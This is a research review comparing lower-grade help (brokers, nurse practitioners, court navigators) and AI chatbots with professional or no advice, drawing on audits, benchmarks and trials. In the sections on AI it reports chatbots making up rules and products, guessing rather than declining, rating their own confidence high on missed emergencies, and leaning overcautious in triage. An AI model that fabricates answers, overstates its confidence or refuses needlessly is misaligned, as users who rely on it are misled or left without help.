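Between 1999 and 2009, broker clients earned 1.85% a year after fees, while target-date funds matched to their ages would have earned 4.83%. On $10,000, the difference is about $300 a year, of which the brokers' average fee of 0.90% explains $90. Luck also helped the target-date funds, because they held fewer shares early in the period and more later, which suited the market. But after adjusting for risk, broker clients still earned about 2.1 percentage points a year less. They put more money into funds that paid brokers higher fees, and in a 2012 survey only 23% of those still using the broker firm felt they understood how much their adviser earned.

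Among people likely to want a broker, the paper also compares those who joined shortly before the change with those who joined shortly after. In 2009 the later group earned more for each unit of risk they took, even when everyone in a target-date fund was excluded. This is weaker evidence than the eleven-year comparison because it covers only one year, when share prices were recovering from the financial crisis.

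The brokers did help in one way, by getting some clients to take more market risk. In their summary of the final paper, Chalmers and Reuter report that among people likely to want a broker, those who had one held portfolios with a beta 0.20 higher than similar people without one. Beta measures market risk and is 0 for cash and 1 for the stock market as a whole. This supports the idea in "Money Doctors" that a trusted adviser makes nervous savers willing to invest.

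Whether that was worth the price depends on what the saver would otherwise have done. Suppose shares are expected to return four percentage points a year more than cash, and both the broker's portfolio and the target-date fund have a beta of about 0.8. The target-date fund should then beat cash by 3.2 points a year, and the broker's portfolio, which returns 2.1 points less for the same risk, should beat cash by 1.1. Having a broker therefore helps a saver who would otherwise have stayed in cash but hurts one who would otherwise have held the target-date fund.

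Only 29% of recent joiners who seemed likely to want a broker but didn't use one left everything in the money market fund. On average, the extra risk that brokers encouraged was worth about 0.8 points a year (0.20 × 4), slightly less than their fee. So even before the target-date fund was available, brokers probably helped only the most cautious savers.

Those are expected gains, and they did not occur in this period. Short-term US government debt paid nearly 3% a year on average from 1999 to 2009, so many broker clients would have done better in cash. It was a bad decade for shares, but a saver in 1999 could not have known it would be.

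In testimony, Reuter (2015) noted that the Department of Labor and the White House's Council of Economic Advisers had cited his work with his co-authors as evidence that conflicted advice was common and costly, and he agreed that it was. The department then issued a rule holding brokers to a stricter duty, but an appeals court struck it down in 2018. The Oregon results, however, support removing brokers only where savers have a good alternative. Reuter and his co-authors thought that if the universities had removed the brokers without adding target-date funds, some savers would have taken much less risk.

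The employees in the study were also unusually well educated, and about nine in ten correctly answered all four of the survey's questions on basic finance. People who know less could gain more from a broker but would also find it harder to spot a bad one.

### What regulators should count

Reuter and Schoar (2024), in their research review *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*, argue that a regulator who tightens the rules should ask whether advice gets better, how many households can still get it, and how each group of households would invest without it. Most research covers only the first question. It typically compares clients' portfolios with an ideal such as a low-cost index fund, which many clients would never have found on their own.

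In 2001, regulators in five of Canada's ten provinces imposed stricter requirements on people who sold mutual funds. Linnainmaa and colleagues estimated that, as a result, the share of households with an adviser fell by 3 percentage points, from 35%, and the share that held any mutual funds fell by 2.3 points. If the whole drop in fund ownership came from households losing access to an adviser, about three-quarters of those households did not invest in funds without one.

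This figure suggests that the alternative to advice was often cash, and in that case even a mediocre adviser helps. But the study did not measure how much the stricter rules improved advice for everyone else, so we can't tell from it whether the reform was worthwhile overall. British researchers never produced a similar figure for the 2012 reforms.

Rules can also cause the wrong clients to lose their advisers. From 2013, Australia required advisers to ask clients every two years whether they wanted to continue. Reuter and Schoar report that experienced investors who left tended to do so after seeing the fees, and could probably manage alone. Less experienced investors often lost their adviser because they didn't reply.

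Whether an adviser helps or harms a client can also depend on the client's existing portfolio. In a study by Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, trained actors posing as clients with different portfolios visited American advisers. Advisers gave useful help when it also earned them fees, for example by telling a client to sell a large holding in her employer's shares. But when a client already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio, they tried to move her into more expensive funds, which would have left her worse off than no advice.

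Defaults also have limits. A target-date fund picks investments but doesn't tell people how much to save or withdraw, and having one may make them less likely to seek advice. In American plans run by the pension company TIAA, 2.9% of savers in their fifties who used target-date funds sought advice on retirement income in a given year, compared with 8.3% of those who didn't. Some of the gap may reflect other differences between the two groups. Reuter and Schoar also point out that regulators can set defaults much more easily in workplace pensions than in accounts that people open themselves.

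The tenant in Leeds faces this problem. Since 2021, UK pension providers have had to offer four ready-made investment options to customers who start drawing on a pension without advice. These would give her a reasonable place to keep the £40,000, but they wouldn't help her judge whether £400 a month is too much to take out.

### Nurses doing doctors' work

Trials in health are much better, because researchers can randomly assign patients to a nurse or a doctor. Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues (2018), in *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care*, combined 18 such trials for Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence. The nurses did the same work as the doctors, such as seeing patients with new complaints or managing diabetes.

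Patients did about as well with nurses as with doctors. In eight trials with 36,529 patients, 4.8 per 1,000 died under nurse-led care and 6.3 per 1,000 under doctor-led care, but the range of uncertainty included no difference. Blood pressure and patient satisfaction were probably slightly better with nurses. Nurses probably also spent longer with each patient, which may partly explain the higher satisfaction. The reviewers could not tell whether using nurses saved money.

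These trials compare nurses with doctors, so they provide no direct evidence about people who would otherwise see nobody. They measure the loss to switchers in the earlier formula, which seems close to zero for routine care. If so, hiring nurses is a clear gain when it gives more people access to care. In many of the trials the nurse could ask a doctor for help, so the results may not apply to nurses working alone. The reviewers could not say what level of training a nurse needs.

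In harder cases, though, lower-grade help can do worse. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) compared doctors with nurse practitioners, who are registered nurses with advanced degrees, in American emergency departments for military veterans, where chance partly determined which of them a patient saw. On average, the nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11% longer and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions within 30 days, according to the American Medical Association's *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*. The association lobbies against independent practice for nurses, but it was reporting a study that a leading economics journal had accepted.

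The gap varied with the complexity and severity of the case, and the differences within each profession were larger than the difference between them. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be better than a randomly chosen doctor 38% of the time. A professional title is therefore a fairly weak guide to who will give better care, even when the average difference is real.

### Letting nurses work alone

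American states decide whether nurse practitioners need a doctor's supervision, and many have dropped the requirement at different times. Researchers can compare how health changed in those states with how it changed in states that kept the requirement. This comes closer to testing help against no help, because some patients in the states that dropped it had no doctor to see.

Alexander and Schnell (2017), in *Just What the Nurse Practitioner Ordered*, studied laws passed between 1990 and 2014 that let nurse practitioners prescribe medicines independently. People in those states reported 0.17 fewer days of poor mental health a month, a fall of 5%. The estimated average effect on deaths linked to mental health was too imprecise to be sure of. In counties short of psychiatrists, however, the laws led to an additional drop of over five such deaths per quarter (11% of the average) and almost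 two suicides.

The larger gains where doctors are scarce are what we would expect if the laws mainly helped people who would otherwise have gone untreated. The study also found more prescriptions for antidepressants and antipsychotics among low-income patients in these places, although that data began only in 2006. Opioid prescriptions rose too, which is a serious drawback in a country with so many overdoses. Deaths linked to mental health, which the study defines to include overdoses, still fell.

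*Supply-Side Health Policy* (2023) reports a much larger benefit. It estimates that relaxing the rules on nurse practitioners cut deaths that timely care can prevent by 12 per 100,000 people, with larger reductions in rural areas. Across the United States, that rate would mean about 40,000 fewer deaths a year. This is a lot to attribute to a change in supervision rules, particularly when other studies find that the rules changed little else.

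Dillender, Lo Sasso and colleagues (2022) found that after states relaxed their rules, employers advertised more jobs for nurse practitioners and their pay rose. But employment grew only mildly, because training more of them takes years. McMichael (2025), in *Scope‐of‐practice laws and the practice patterns of nurse practitioners and physician assistants*, found no sign that nurse practitioners treated patients differently afterwards, and only some evidence that more of them worked in rural areas. A small shift towards places without doctors could still save lives. The states that changed their laws may also have been improving health in other ways at the same time.

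A newer study found little effect of any kind, although its summary describes better access and outcomes. *Variations in Nurse Practitioner full practice authority in the United States* (Fitzpatrick, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) examined Connecticut, Maryland and Minnesota, which had each made a single abrupt change. Its simplest estimate is that visits to nurse practitioners for primary care rose by 2.7 percentage points. With full controls for local conditions, the estimate falls to 1 point, well within the margin of error. The total number of emergency visits did not differ between the groups of states, and the differences in patients' ability to manage daily activities were negligible.

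The three states have more doctors per person than the national average, so they are unlikely places to find large gains. The results there are compatible with those of Alexander and Schnell, who found the greatest benefit where doctors were scarce.

Markowitz and Smith (2024) found no evidence that independent practice led to more malpractice payouts or disciplinary reports against nurse practitioners. Payouts are a limited measure because most patients harmed by poor care never sue, but a large increase in serious harm would probably have shown up in the payouts or reports.

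### Offers of legal help

Legal researchers have run fewer trials, and the best known surprised lawyers. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) studied a student law clinic that represented people appealing for unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. The clinic could not take everyone, so the researchers decided at random who would be offered help. Of the people offered help, 76% won their appeal, compared with 72% of those who were not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the offer delayed the decision by about two weeks, which matters to someone with no income.

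Some people in the comparison group found a representative elsewhere, so the trial measured the effect of one clinic's offer of help and could not show how much representation itself helped. Many people without help also won. In these appeals, a hearing officer does part of a lawyer's job by questioning both sides and drawing out the facts. People get this help by default, which left little for a student advocate to add.

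The same researchers, with Hennessy, then ran two trials with tenants facing eviction. Both compared an offer of full representation with partial help, in which a lawyer helps with some of the case and the tenant handles the rest. Neither trial had a group that got no help.

In a district court, all 129 tenants could attend a session on how to fill in the court forms, and a random group was also offered a lawyer for the whole case. About two-thirds of that group kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. They also saved or received money worth an average of 9.4 months' rent, against 1.9 for the others. In a specialised housing court, the alternative to full representation was help from a lawyer in the courthouse on the day of the hearing. Among 184 cases there, the offer of full representation made no statistically significant difference.

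Tenants without full representation got much more help in the second trial, where they had a lawyer beside them during negotiations, than in the first, where they attended a session about forms. The two results therefore may not contradict each other, although some readers thought they did. The trials also differed in the court, in how the legal aid offices found their clients and in how hard the lawyers fought, and the researchers could not separate these explanations.

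The district court result is a reason for caution about AI tools that help tenants fill in forms. Two-thirds of the tenants who received that kind of partial help lost their homes, in a court where a lawyer could have prevented many of those losses. The help may still have been better than none, but the trial could not measure that.

From 2014, New York courts let trained nonlawyers, called court navigators, help unrepresented tenants and debtors. Navigators could explain the process, help with forms, accompany people into the courtroom and answer a judge's factual questions there. They could not give legal advice or argue the case.

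Sandefur and Clarke evaluated the scheme in 2016. Tenants who had a navigator's help with their written answer to the landlord raised more than twice as many defences as those without help. Judges ordered landlords to make repairs about 50% more often in these cases. In one pilot in Brooklyn, trained caseworkers helped tenants throughout their cases. Marshals evicted none of those tenants, while citywide there was about one such eviction for every nine cases of unpaid rent.

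These are the most encouraging legal results for lower-grade help, and they compare it with no help. However, navigators were not randomly assigned, so the tenants who accepted help may have been more organised or had stronger cases. The Brooklyn pilot was also small. The scheme probably did some good, since being organised seems unlikely on its own to lead a tenant to raise twice as many defences, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

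### England and Wales after the 2013 legal aid cuts

The legal aid cuts of April 2013 are an example of a government removing help and providing little in its place. They ended funding for most disputes between separating parents, most debt and employment cases, and nearly all advice on welfare benefits. The number of people with legal aid for a benefits problem fell from about 83,000 in the year before the cuts to about 440 four years later.

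Many people carried on without a lawyer. Neither side had one in about one in seven private family cases in early 2013, and in more than one in three by 2019. Ministers had expected separating couples to turn to mediation, which legal aid still covered. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, reported in 2014 that the number of mediation assessments had fallen by more than half. It fell because solicitors had been sending couples to mediators, and fewer people now saw a solicitor.

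A cheap adviser can therefore be valuable for leading people to other help, a benefit that trials of the advice itself would miss. The same could apply to AI. If the tenant first asks a chatbot instead of Citizens Advice, it matters whether the answer mentions that the council can inspect her flat.

It is harder to establish what happened to the people who lost advice. The research company Ipsos MORI, working for the Law Society, analysed a survey of people with legal problems. A quarter of those who had early professional advice had solved their problem within three to four months, while a quarter of those without it had done so only after nine months. These figures probably overstate the effect of advice, because the Law Society represents solicitors and people who get early advice may differ from those who don't.

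The Ministry of Justice's own review, published in 2019, included no reliable figure for the costs that the cuts had passed to other services. As with the commission ban, officials had not arranged beforehand to track the people who would lose help, and benefit rules and council budgets changed in the same years.

### What carries over to AI advice

In all three fields, the same help could look valuable or useless depending on the alternative. Brokers helped savers who would have stayed in cash but left those who would have used a target-date fund financially worse off. Nurses working alone did the most good where doctors were scarce. A good default beat the typical broker in Oregon, and student advocates in Massachusetts had little to do when the hearing officer was helpful. It would make sense to compare AI advice with professional advice, with no advice, and with the best cheap alternative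 that people would actually use.

The size of these effects transfers much less well to AI advice, because the people in the studies had advantages that an AI system usually lacks. The nurses were trained and licensed, and many could call a doctor. A nurse can also listen to the tenant's chest and notice that she has lost weight, while a chatbot generally has to rely on what the tenant thinks to mention. Clinics and courts also chose which problems to give to nurses and navigators, whereas people ask a general-purpose AI system about anything, including the cases that Chan and Chen found hardest for nurse practitioners.

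People may also act differently on advice from a human. In the Oregon survey, 43% of savers with the broker firm said they put advice into practice within two weeks, compared with 27% of other savers. Navigators accompanied tenants to hearings. An AI system can draft a letter about damp, but the tenant still has to send it, and she may give up when the landlord ignores it.

AI has some advantages over lower-grade human help. Relaxing the rules on nurse practitioners did little for access, partly because there were too few of them. An AI company can serve more users almost immediately, so if its advice is good enough to help people who have no professional to ask, the benefits could spread much further than those in the nursing studies. Human advice is also less tailored than people assume. Foerster and colleagues studied more than 10,000 Canadian financial advisers and found that a client's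 portfolio depended more on which adviser she had than on her own circumstances. An AI system that takes account of what the tenant says about her rent and health could easily give more tailored advice.

Trial results for human helpers also stay relevant for longer than results for AI. Nurses trained today work in much the same way as those in trials from 2000, but an AI company can replace its model several times while researchers are still following the first patients. Evaluators of AI advice would need quicker measures, such as whether users rang a doctor or met a court deadline, and would have to repeat the trial when the system changed substantially.

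AI advice can be worse than the simple guidance people already have. The National Health Service tells people to see a doctor about any cough that lasts more than three weeks. The tenant has had hers for five, so she would see a doctor if she followed that advice on a pharmacy poster. A chatbot that discussed the possible causes and concluded that a virus was likely could leave her worse off than the poster, even if it was right about the odds.

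## How accurate AI answers are when tested without users

Researchers can test AI answers much faster without recruiting users, so they can almost keep pace with new models. They mostly use two designs.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme that experts write in advance. Researchers send the questions to a model, and people or another AI system mark the replies against the scheme. Every model gets the same questions, so benchmarks are good for comparing models and tracking change over time.

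In an audit, testers open the public product as a customer would, type in a consumer question and have experts judge the answer. Audits cover the web searches, links and adverts that a company adds to its model, which most benchmarks leave out. But checking each answer takes a lot of work, so audits tend to be small.

### Money and consumer rights

Which?, the British consumer organisation, published an audit of six AI tools in November 2025. Its testers asked 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights, and its experts marked the 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Perplexity came top with 71%, ChatGPT got 64% and Meta AI came last with 55%. An accurate answer could lose marks for a missing warning or a muddled layout, so these scores are not error rates.

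Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that testers included a deliberate mistake or garbled wording in each subject they asked about. They asked how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance", when the limit is £20,000. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure, but ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules. When testers asked about tax refunds, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to companies that charge high fees for a claim anyone can make for free.

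In 2026 Which? put 15 popular personal finance questions to the free versions of five AI tools. Overall scores ranged from 60% to 68%, and accuracy from 58% to 67%. The tools did well on questions that many websites answer, such as how equity release works, but worse when the facts had changed or depended on the country. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had ended in October 2024, and ChatGPT made up a savings product. When the testers didn't mention that they were in the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini gave American rules on travel insurance for people with medical conditions.

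Perplexity went from first place in the earlier audit to joint last in this one, which suggests that rankings based on so few questions mean little. Google objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample, and OpenAI said its own tests gave different results. Josh Wilson, who ran the audit, told Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?* that the scope for harm would be enormous even if only one user in 10 or 20 got answers like these. That may be true, but the effect of AI advice on the other nine or 19 users also matters.

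Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, ran a much larger benchmark, putting 121 questions to 18 models five times each (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*). An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. The 17 models still in service passed 43% of the time on average, with 54% on the easiest questions and 12% on hard ones that combined several tax rules. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the time.

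The 57% failure rate is less serious than it sounds, because more than half of the failures were omissions. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures (about 3.5% of all answers) and outdated guidance made up 2.3% (about 1.3% of all answers). Saturn's customers are also advisers, who would benefit if people distrusted chatbots. The gap between free and paid models is harder to dismiss. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%, and people who can't afford an adviser are probably more likely to use the free ones.

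Investment recommendations are harder to score because there is often no single right answer. In a study described in King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), 190 professional advisers and nine models chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Over 20 years, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 under the most cautious AI set-up and £230,700 under the average human recommendation.

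An adviser's fee removes most of that lead. By the study's calculation, the client would do better with the AI if the adviser charged more than 1.03% a year. At the average charges in the FCA's 2020 evaluation, 2.4% at the start and 0.8% a year, the human adviser's client would end up with about £192,000, almost the same as the AI's client. The study did not compare the AI or the human adviser with a savings account, where millions of people without an adviser keep their money.

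### Health and missed emergencies

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known health benchmark, in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations, and 262 doctors helped to write about 48,000 criteria for judging the replies. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, marks the replies. Its marks matched doctors' marks about as often as doctors matched each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Average scores doubled within a year, but *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that models' worst-case scores were a third lower. Worst-case scores matter because a patient who gets only one answer may get a bad one.

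An AI's score depends heavily on the choice of questions. OpenAI deliberately included extra-hard conversations in HealthBench Professional, a harder test of clinical work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on this test in the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI built for clinicians, while doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. When doctors tried the same product on their everyday clinical work, they rated 99.6% of 6,924 responses safe and accurate.

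The free version of ChatGPT has improved too. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of doctors preferred answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, which is free to all users, to answers by other doctors, and found that the model missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, and writing a reply is only part of a doctor's job.

Independent researchers have focused on triage, the decision about how soon someone needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. When the patient needed to go to an emergency department immediately, 52% of the answers recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead.

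That figure comes from four case descriptions covering two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a further test with textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, the service missed no emergencies in 128 answers.

The miss rate also depends on how researchers ask for and mark the answer. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four cases to six leading models. The models missed 17% of the emergencies when they had to pick a letter from a list and 50% when they answered a patient-style message in their own words. But in all the free-text misses, the models advised being seen the same day, which the marking scheme counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". In many free-text answers, the models also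 told the patient what to check and when to go to hospital, which a one-letter answer can't include.

| Test | Emergency cases | Share of answers that were not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health | 4 | 52% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, six models | the same 4 | 17% by letter, 50% in free text |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues, 15 chatbots | 28, all psychiatric | 5.5% |
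| Xiao and colleagues, three chatbots | 50, all respiratory | 8%, 16% and 22% |

The last two tests are the most informative because they cover many more emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested public chatbots in July 2026 on 150 questions about breathing and lung problems. Doctors marked the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. The miss rate was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. The companies have since released newer models, so the current rates may be lower.

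In Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues' *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 97% of the chatbots' triage errors were on the cautious side. Two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level of urgency only 63% of the time.

The tenant's cough is not an emergency, but she should see a doctor soon. ChatGPT Health did best on cases that called for a doctor's appointment within weeks, getting 93% of them right. If a chatbot were too cautious, she would see a doctor sooner than necessary. That would do her little harm, but millions of unnecessary appointments would cost the health service a lot. Caution is less useful for questions about her pension, because the cautious answer, "speak to a financial adviser", sends her to someone who probably won't take her on.

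### Legal questions

In 2024, Dahl and colleagues asked AI models about randomly chosen American federal court cases. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time, and Meta's Llama 2 did so 88% of the time. Magesh and colleagues then tested commercial legal research tools that look up real documents before answering, and found false information in 17% to 33% of answers. Cases made up by AI have also appeared in court filings.

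Those rates are for models that companies replaced long ago, and they come from questions that lawyers ask. A tenant with a damp home needs to know who can make the landlord act, what evidence to keep and what deadlines apply, and she rarely needs a case citation.

The 2025 Which? audit came closer to such problems. Its testers asked what to do if a builder does a bad job or keeps a deposit, and Gemini suggested withholding money. Which? advises against that because it can put the customer in breach of contract. On slow broadband, Meta AI and Google's AI Overviews wrongly implied that any customer could leave without a penalty, when only some providers have signed up to the code that allows it. Laughlin adds that the tools often overlooked differences in the law between parts of the UK. For example, a Scottish tribunal can order a landlord to make repairs, but it has no power over homes in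 England. The published scores combine all four subjects, so they don't show how often the legal answers were wrong.

### Guessing

Accuracy scores count a wrong answer and "I don't know" as the same failure, but the two have very different consequences for someone who relies on the response. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, distinguishes them using a set of hard factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, the firm calculates the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, and calls this the hallucination rate.

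In November 2026 the firm put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that lets the model reason longest. In October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at the same setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google's models guessed much less often, with rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Two models could both have an accuracy of 60% on 100 hard questions but differ in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining. If the first model answered 59% of the remaining 40 questions incorrectly, it would give about 24 wrong answers and decline 16 questions, so 72% of the answers it gave would be right. If the second answered only 4% of them incorrectly, it would give one or two wrong answers and decline the others, so 97% of its answers would be right.

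A low rate does not make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September, the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 1%, for a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B.

The rate also doesn't measure how often users get false answers, because it leaves out every question the model gets right. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for the original GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own hallucination figure for Astra, from a different test, was 4.2% in the first version of its launch announcement and 2% a few hours later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The rise from 51% to 59% may not mean that OpenAI's models have got worse, because in October Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the questions that had become too easy.

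A model's guesses do more harm to a user without an adviser than to a professional. A solicitor will often sense that an answer is wrong and can look up the law in a few minutes. If she catches three-quarters of the first model's 24 wrong answers, she misses only six, while the tenant might miss them all. When the model guesses, the tenant also doesn't get an "I don't know" that could have sent her to Pension Wise or Citizens Advice.

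She can't rely on the chatbot to warn her, either. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked their chatbots to rate their own confidence, and 96% of the ratings were high, including those for all 23 missed emergencies. An FCA survey found that most consumers check AI output against other sources. That works well for an ISA allowance, which takes seconds to look up, but it is much harder to check whether withholding money from a builder is wise.

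### Why accuracy is not net value

Suppose 100 people have each had a short flight delayed for long enough to be owed £220, and none of them would have claimed without advice. They ask an AI system that is right 90% of the time. Ninety of them claim and collect a total of £19,800. The other ten are wrongly told they are owed nothing, so they don't claim and are no worse off. The average gain is £198 per person.

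Now suppose 100 people aged 58, each with a £40,000 pension and no other taxable income, ask the same system what to do with it. Without advice, they would have left the money alone. Ninety of them get sound advice to move to a cheaper fund, which saves each of them £220 in the first year, or £19,800 in total. The other ten are wrongly told that they can withdraw the whole pension tax-free, and do. Only a quarter of it is tax-free, so each of them gets a tax bill of about £3,490, which they could have avoided by spreading the withdrawals over three years. The ten lose £34,900 in total, so the 100 people are on average £151 worse off.

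The system is equally accurate in both cases, and a right answer is worth the same amount. Only the cost of a wrong answer differs. In general, the advice helps on average if

cost of a wrong answer ÷ gain from a right answer < accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)

If 90% of answers are right and a right answer gains £220, a wrong answer can cost up to £1,980, or 9 times the gain, before the advice loses money on average. At 99% accuracy, a wrong answer can cost up to 99 times the gain.

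A single pass mark for every kind of advice would therefore work badly. Requiring 95% accuracy would make the pension advice worth having, with an average gain of about £35, but it would also ban the flight advice, which is 90% accurate and whose errors cost nobody anything. Regulators would do better to base the standard on how much people lose when they follow a wrong answer, which none of these audits or benchmarks measured.

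Strict marking can also make advice look less valuable than it is. Saturn failed any answer that left out a required detail, but someone in debt could still gain a lot from an answer with four of the five details she needed. The answer could be much less useful if the missing detail were a court deadline.

### What the tests leave out

The testers write or choose the questions, generally ones with a clear answer. Xiao and colleagues excluded questions too incomplete to support a clinical judgement, although people often ask such questions. The tenant might type "cough won't go away" without mentioning the five weeks, or ask about the damp without realising that it could be connected to the cough.

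Most of these tests also stop after one reply. A good adviser would ask how long a cough had lasted, and many chatbots would too. When Which? asked how much it could borrow for a mortgage, all five tools asked for some financial details before giving a fuller answer. Single-reply tests don't count a good follow-up question in a chatbot's favour, so they can make it look worse than it is. They can also make it look better than it is by supplying every relevant fact at once, which real users seldom do.

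The tests also don't compare AI answers with what people would have found or decided on their own. Which? criticised ChatGPT and Perplexity for linking to expensive tax-refund companies, but it had earlier found adverts for overpriced visa services in ordinary search results. Someone who used a search engine instead might also have been directed to an overpriced service.

Comparing AI advice with what people would do without it matters most in emergencies. Suppose 100 people are having a severe asthma attack and a chatbot correctly tells 92 of them to go to hospital, a miss rate of 8% and about the best result in Xiao and colleagues' test. If everyone follows the chatbot's advice, 22 more people get emergency care if only 70 would have gone without it, but three fewer do if 95 would have gone anyway.

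## Trials in which people used AI advice

In the asthma example, everyone was assumed to follow the chatbot's advice. Real users leave out symptoms, ask the wrong question, or don't follow a good answer. To find out how much AI advice helps them, researchers have to randomly assign some people to receive it and others to go without, then compare the two groups' outcomes.

As with human helpers, the result depends heavily on what the comparison group has instead. Most people without an adviser still have a search engine, and the measured gain from AI advice is usually smaller when the comparison group can use one than when it has nothing. In other trials, professionals use the AI, so the results are better evidence about the quality of professional help than about people on their own.

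### Against no help

The strongest result comes from mental health. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot they had trained to converse in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy. Through social media adverts, they recruited 210 American adults with depression, an anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them used Therabot while the other 104 were on a waiting list.

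After eight weeks, scores on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27 had fallen by 7.9 points in the Therabot group and 4.2 points in the waiting-list group. An effect size is the difference between two groups divided by how widely people's scores vary, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. The trial's effect sizes were 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for concerns about weight.

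Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* leads with a 51% average fall in depression symptoms among Therabot's users, compared with the start of the trial. People on the waiting list improved by more than half as much without Therabot, probably because people tend to volunteer for a trial when they feel at their worst and many then recover.

A waiting list is the right comparison for people who would otherwise go without help, and almost 75% of the Therabot group were taking no medication and having no other therapy. But it can still make a treatment look more effective than it is, because people who know help is coming may put off things they would otherwise have tried. In 2014 Furukawa and colleagues pooled trials of therapy for depression and found that people on waiting lists did worse than people who got no treatment. Therabot's users also knew they were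 getting the treatment, and they rated their own symptoms.

Staff also read every reply after Therabot had sent it and contacted the user if the reply was inappropriate, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. They corrected Therabot 13 times, or about once for every eight users, for example when it gave medical advice. They stepped in another 15 times because of concerns about a user's safety. At the same rates, a service with a million users would need more than 120,000 corrections and 140,000 safety interventions.

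Nobody knows how many of those 28 cases would have ended badly without the staff, so the trial is evidence about a supervised chatbot. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of similar studies, found that most reported no human monitoring. Heinz said after the trial that no AI agent was ready to work in mental health entirely on its own.

An ordinary chatbot may have some of the same benefits. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which 147 adults were randomly assigned to a therapy app called ChatMind, the standard ChatGPT app or neither. On the same depression questionnaire, both AI groups improved more than the control group, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. The researchers found no significant effect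 on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale.

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two products, and only 39% of the ChatMind group finished all nine sessions, despite reminders twice a week. The comparison still matters because it bears on what people would use without a specialist app. Kuta and colleagues had to tell the control group not to use a chatbot for psychological help. Outside a trial, people get no such instruction, so someone without a therapist may already be confiding in ChatGPT, and a specialist app might add little for them.

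### Against a leaflet or web page

Apart from no advice, written information is the cheapest alternative. An early trial with college students compared Woebot, a scripted therapy chatbot that did not use a language model, with an e-book about depression. After two weeks, Woebot's users had milder depression than the e-book group, with an effect size of about 0.44, but their anxiety was no different, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*.

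*Money talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) describes an online trial that the FCA ran with 9,305 UK adults, in which a web page gave the best results. Each participant played a saver who could put away £200 a month, would not need the money for a year and wanted the best interest rate. They had to choose between an easy access account, a fixed-term account, a cash ISA and a regular saver. The right answer was the regular saver.

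One group read a page of questions and answers like those on MoneyHelper, another had the page and a chatbot called MoneyChatter, and a third had only the chatbot. Of those with only the page, 49% chose the right account. Adding the chatbot made no difference, and replacing the page with it lowered the share by 12 percentage points, to about 37%.

About a quarter of that group never opened the chatbot and so saw no guidance, which explains part of the loss but not all of it. If they guessed at random among the four accounts, about 41% of the people who did open the chatbot must have chosen correctly, still well below 49%. The FCA found a similar rate, 40%, among those who went on to ask it a further question.

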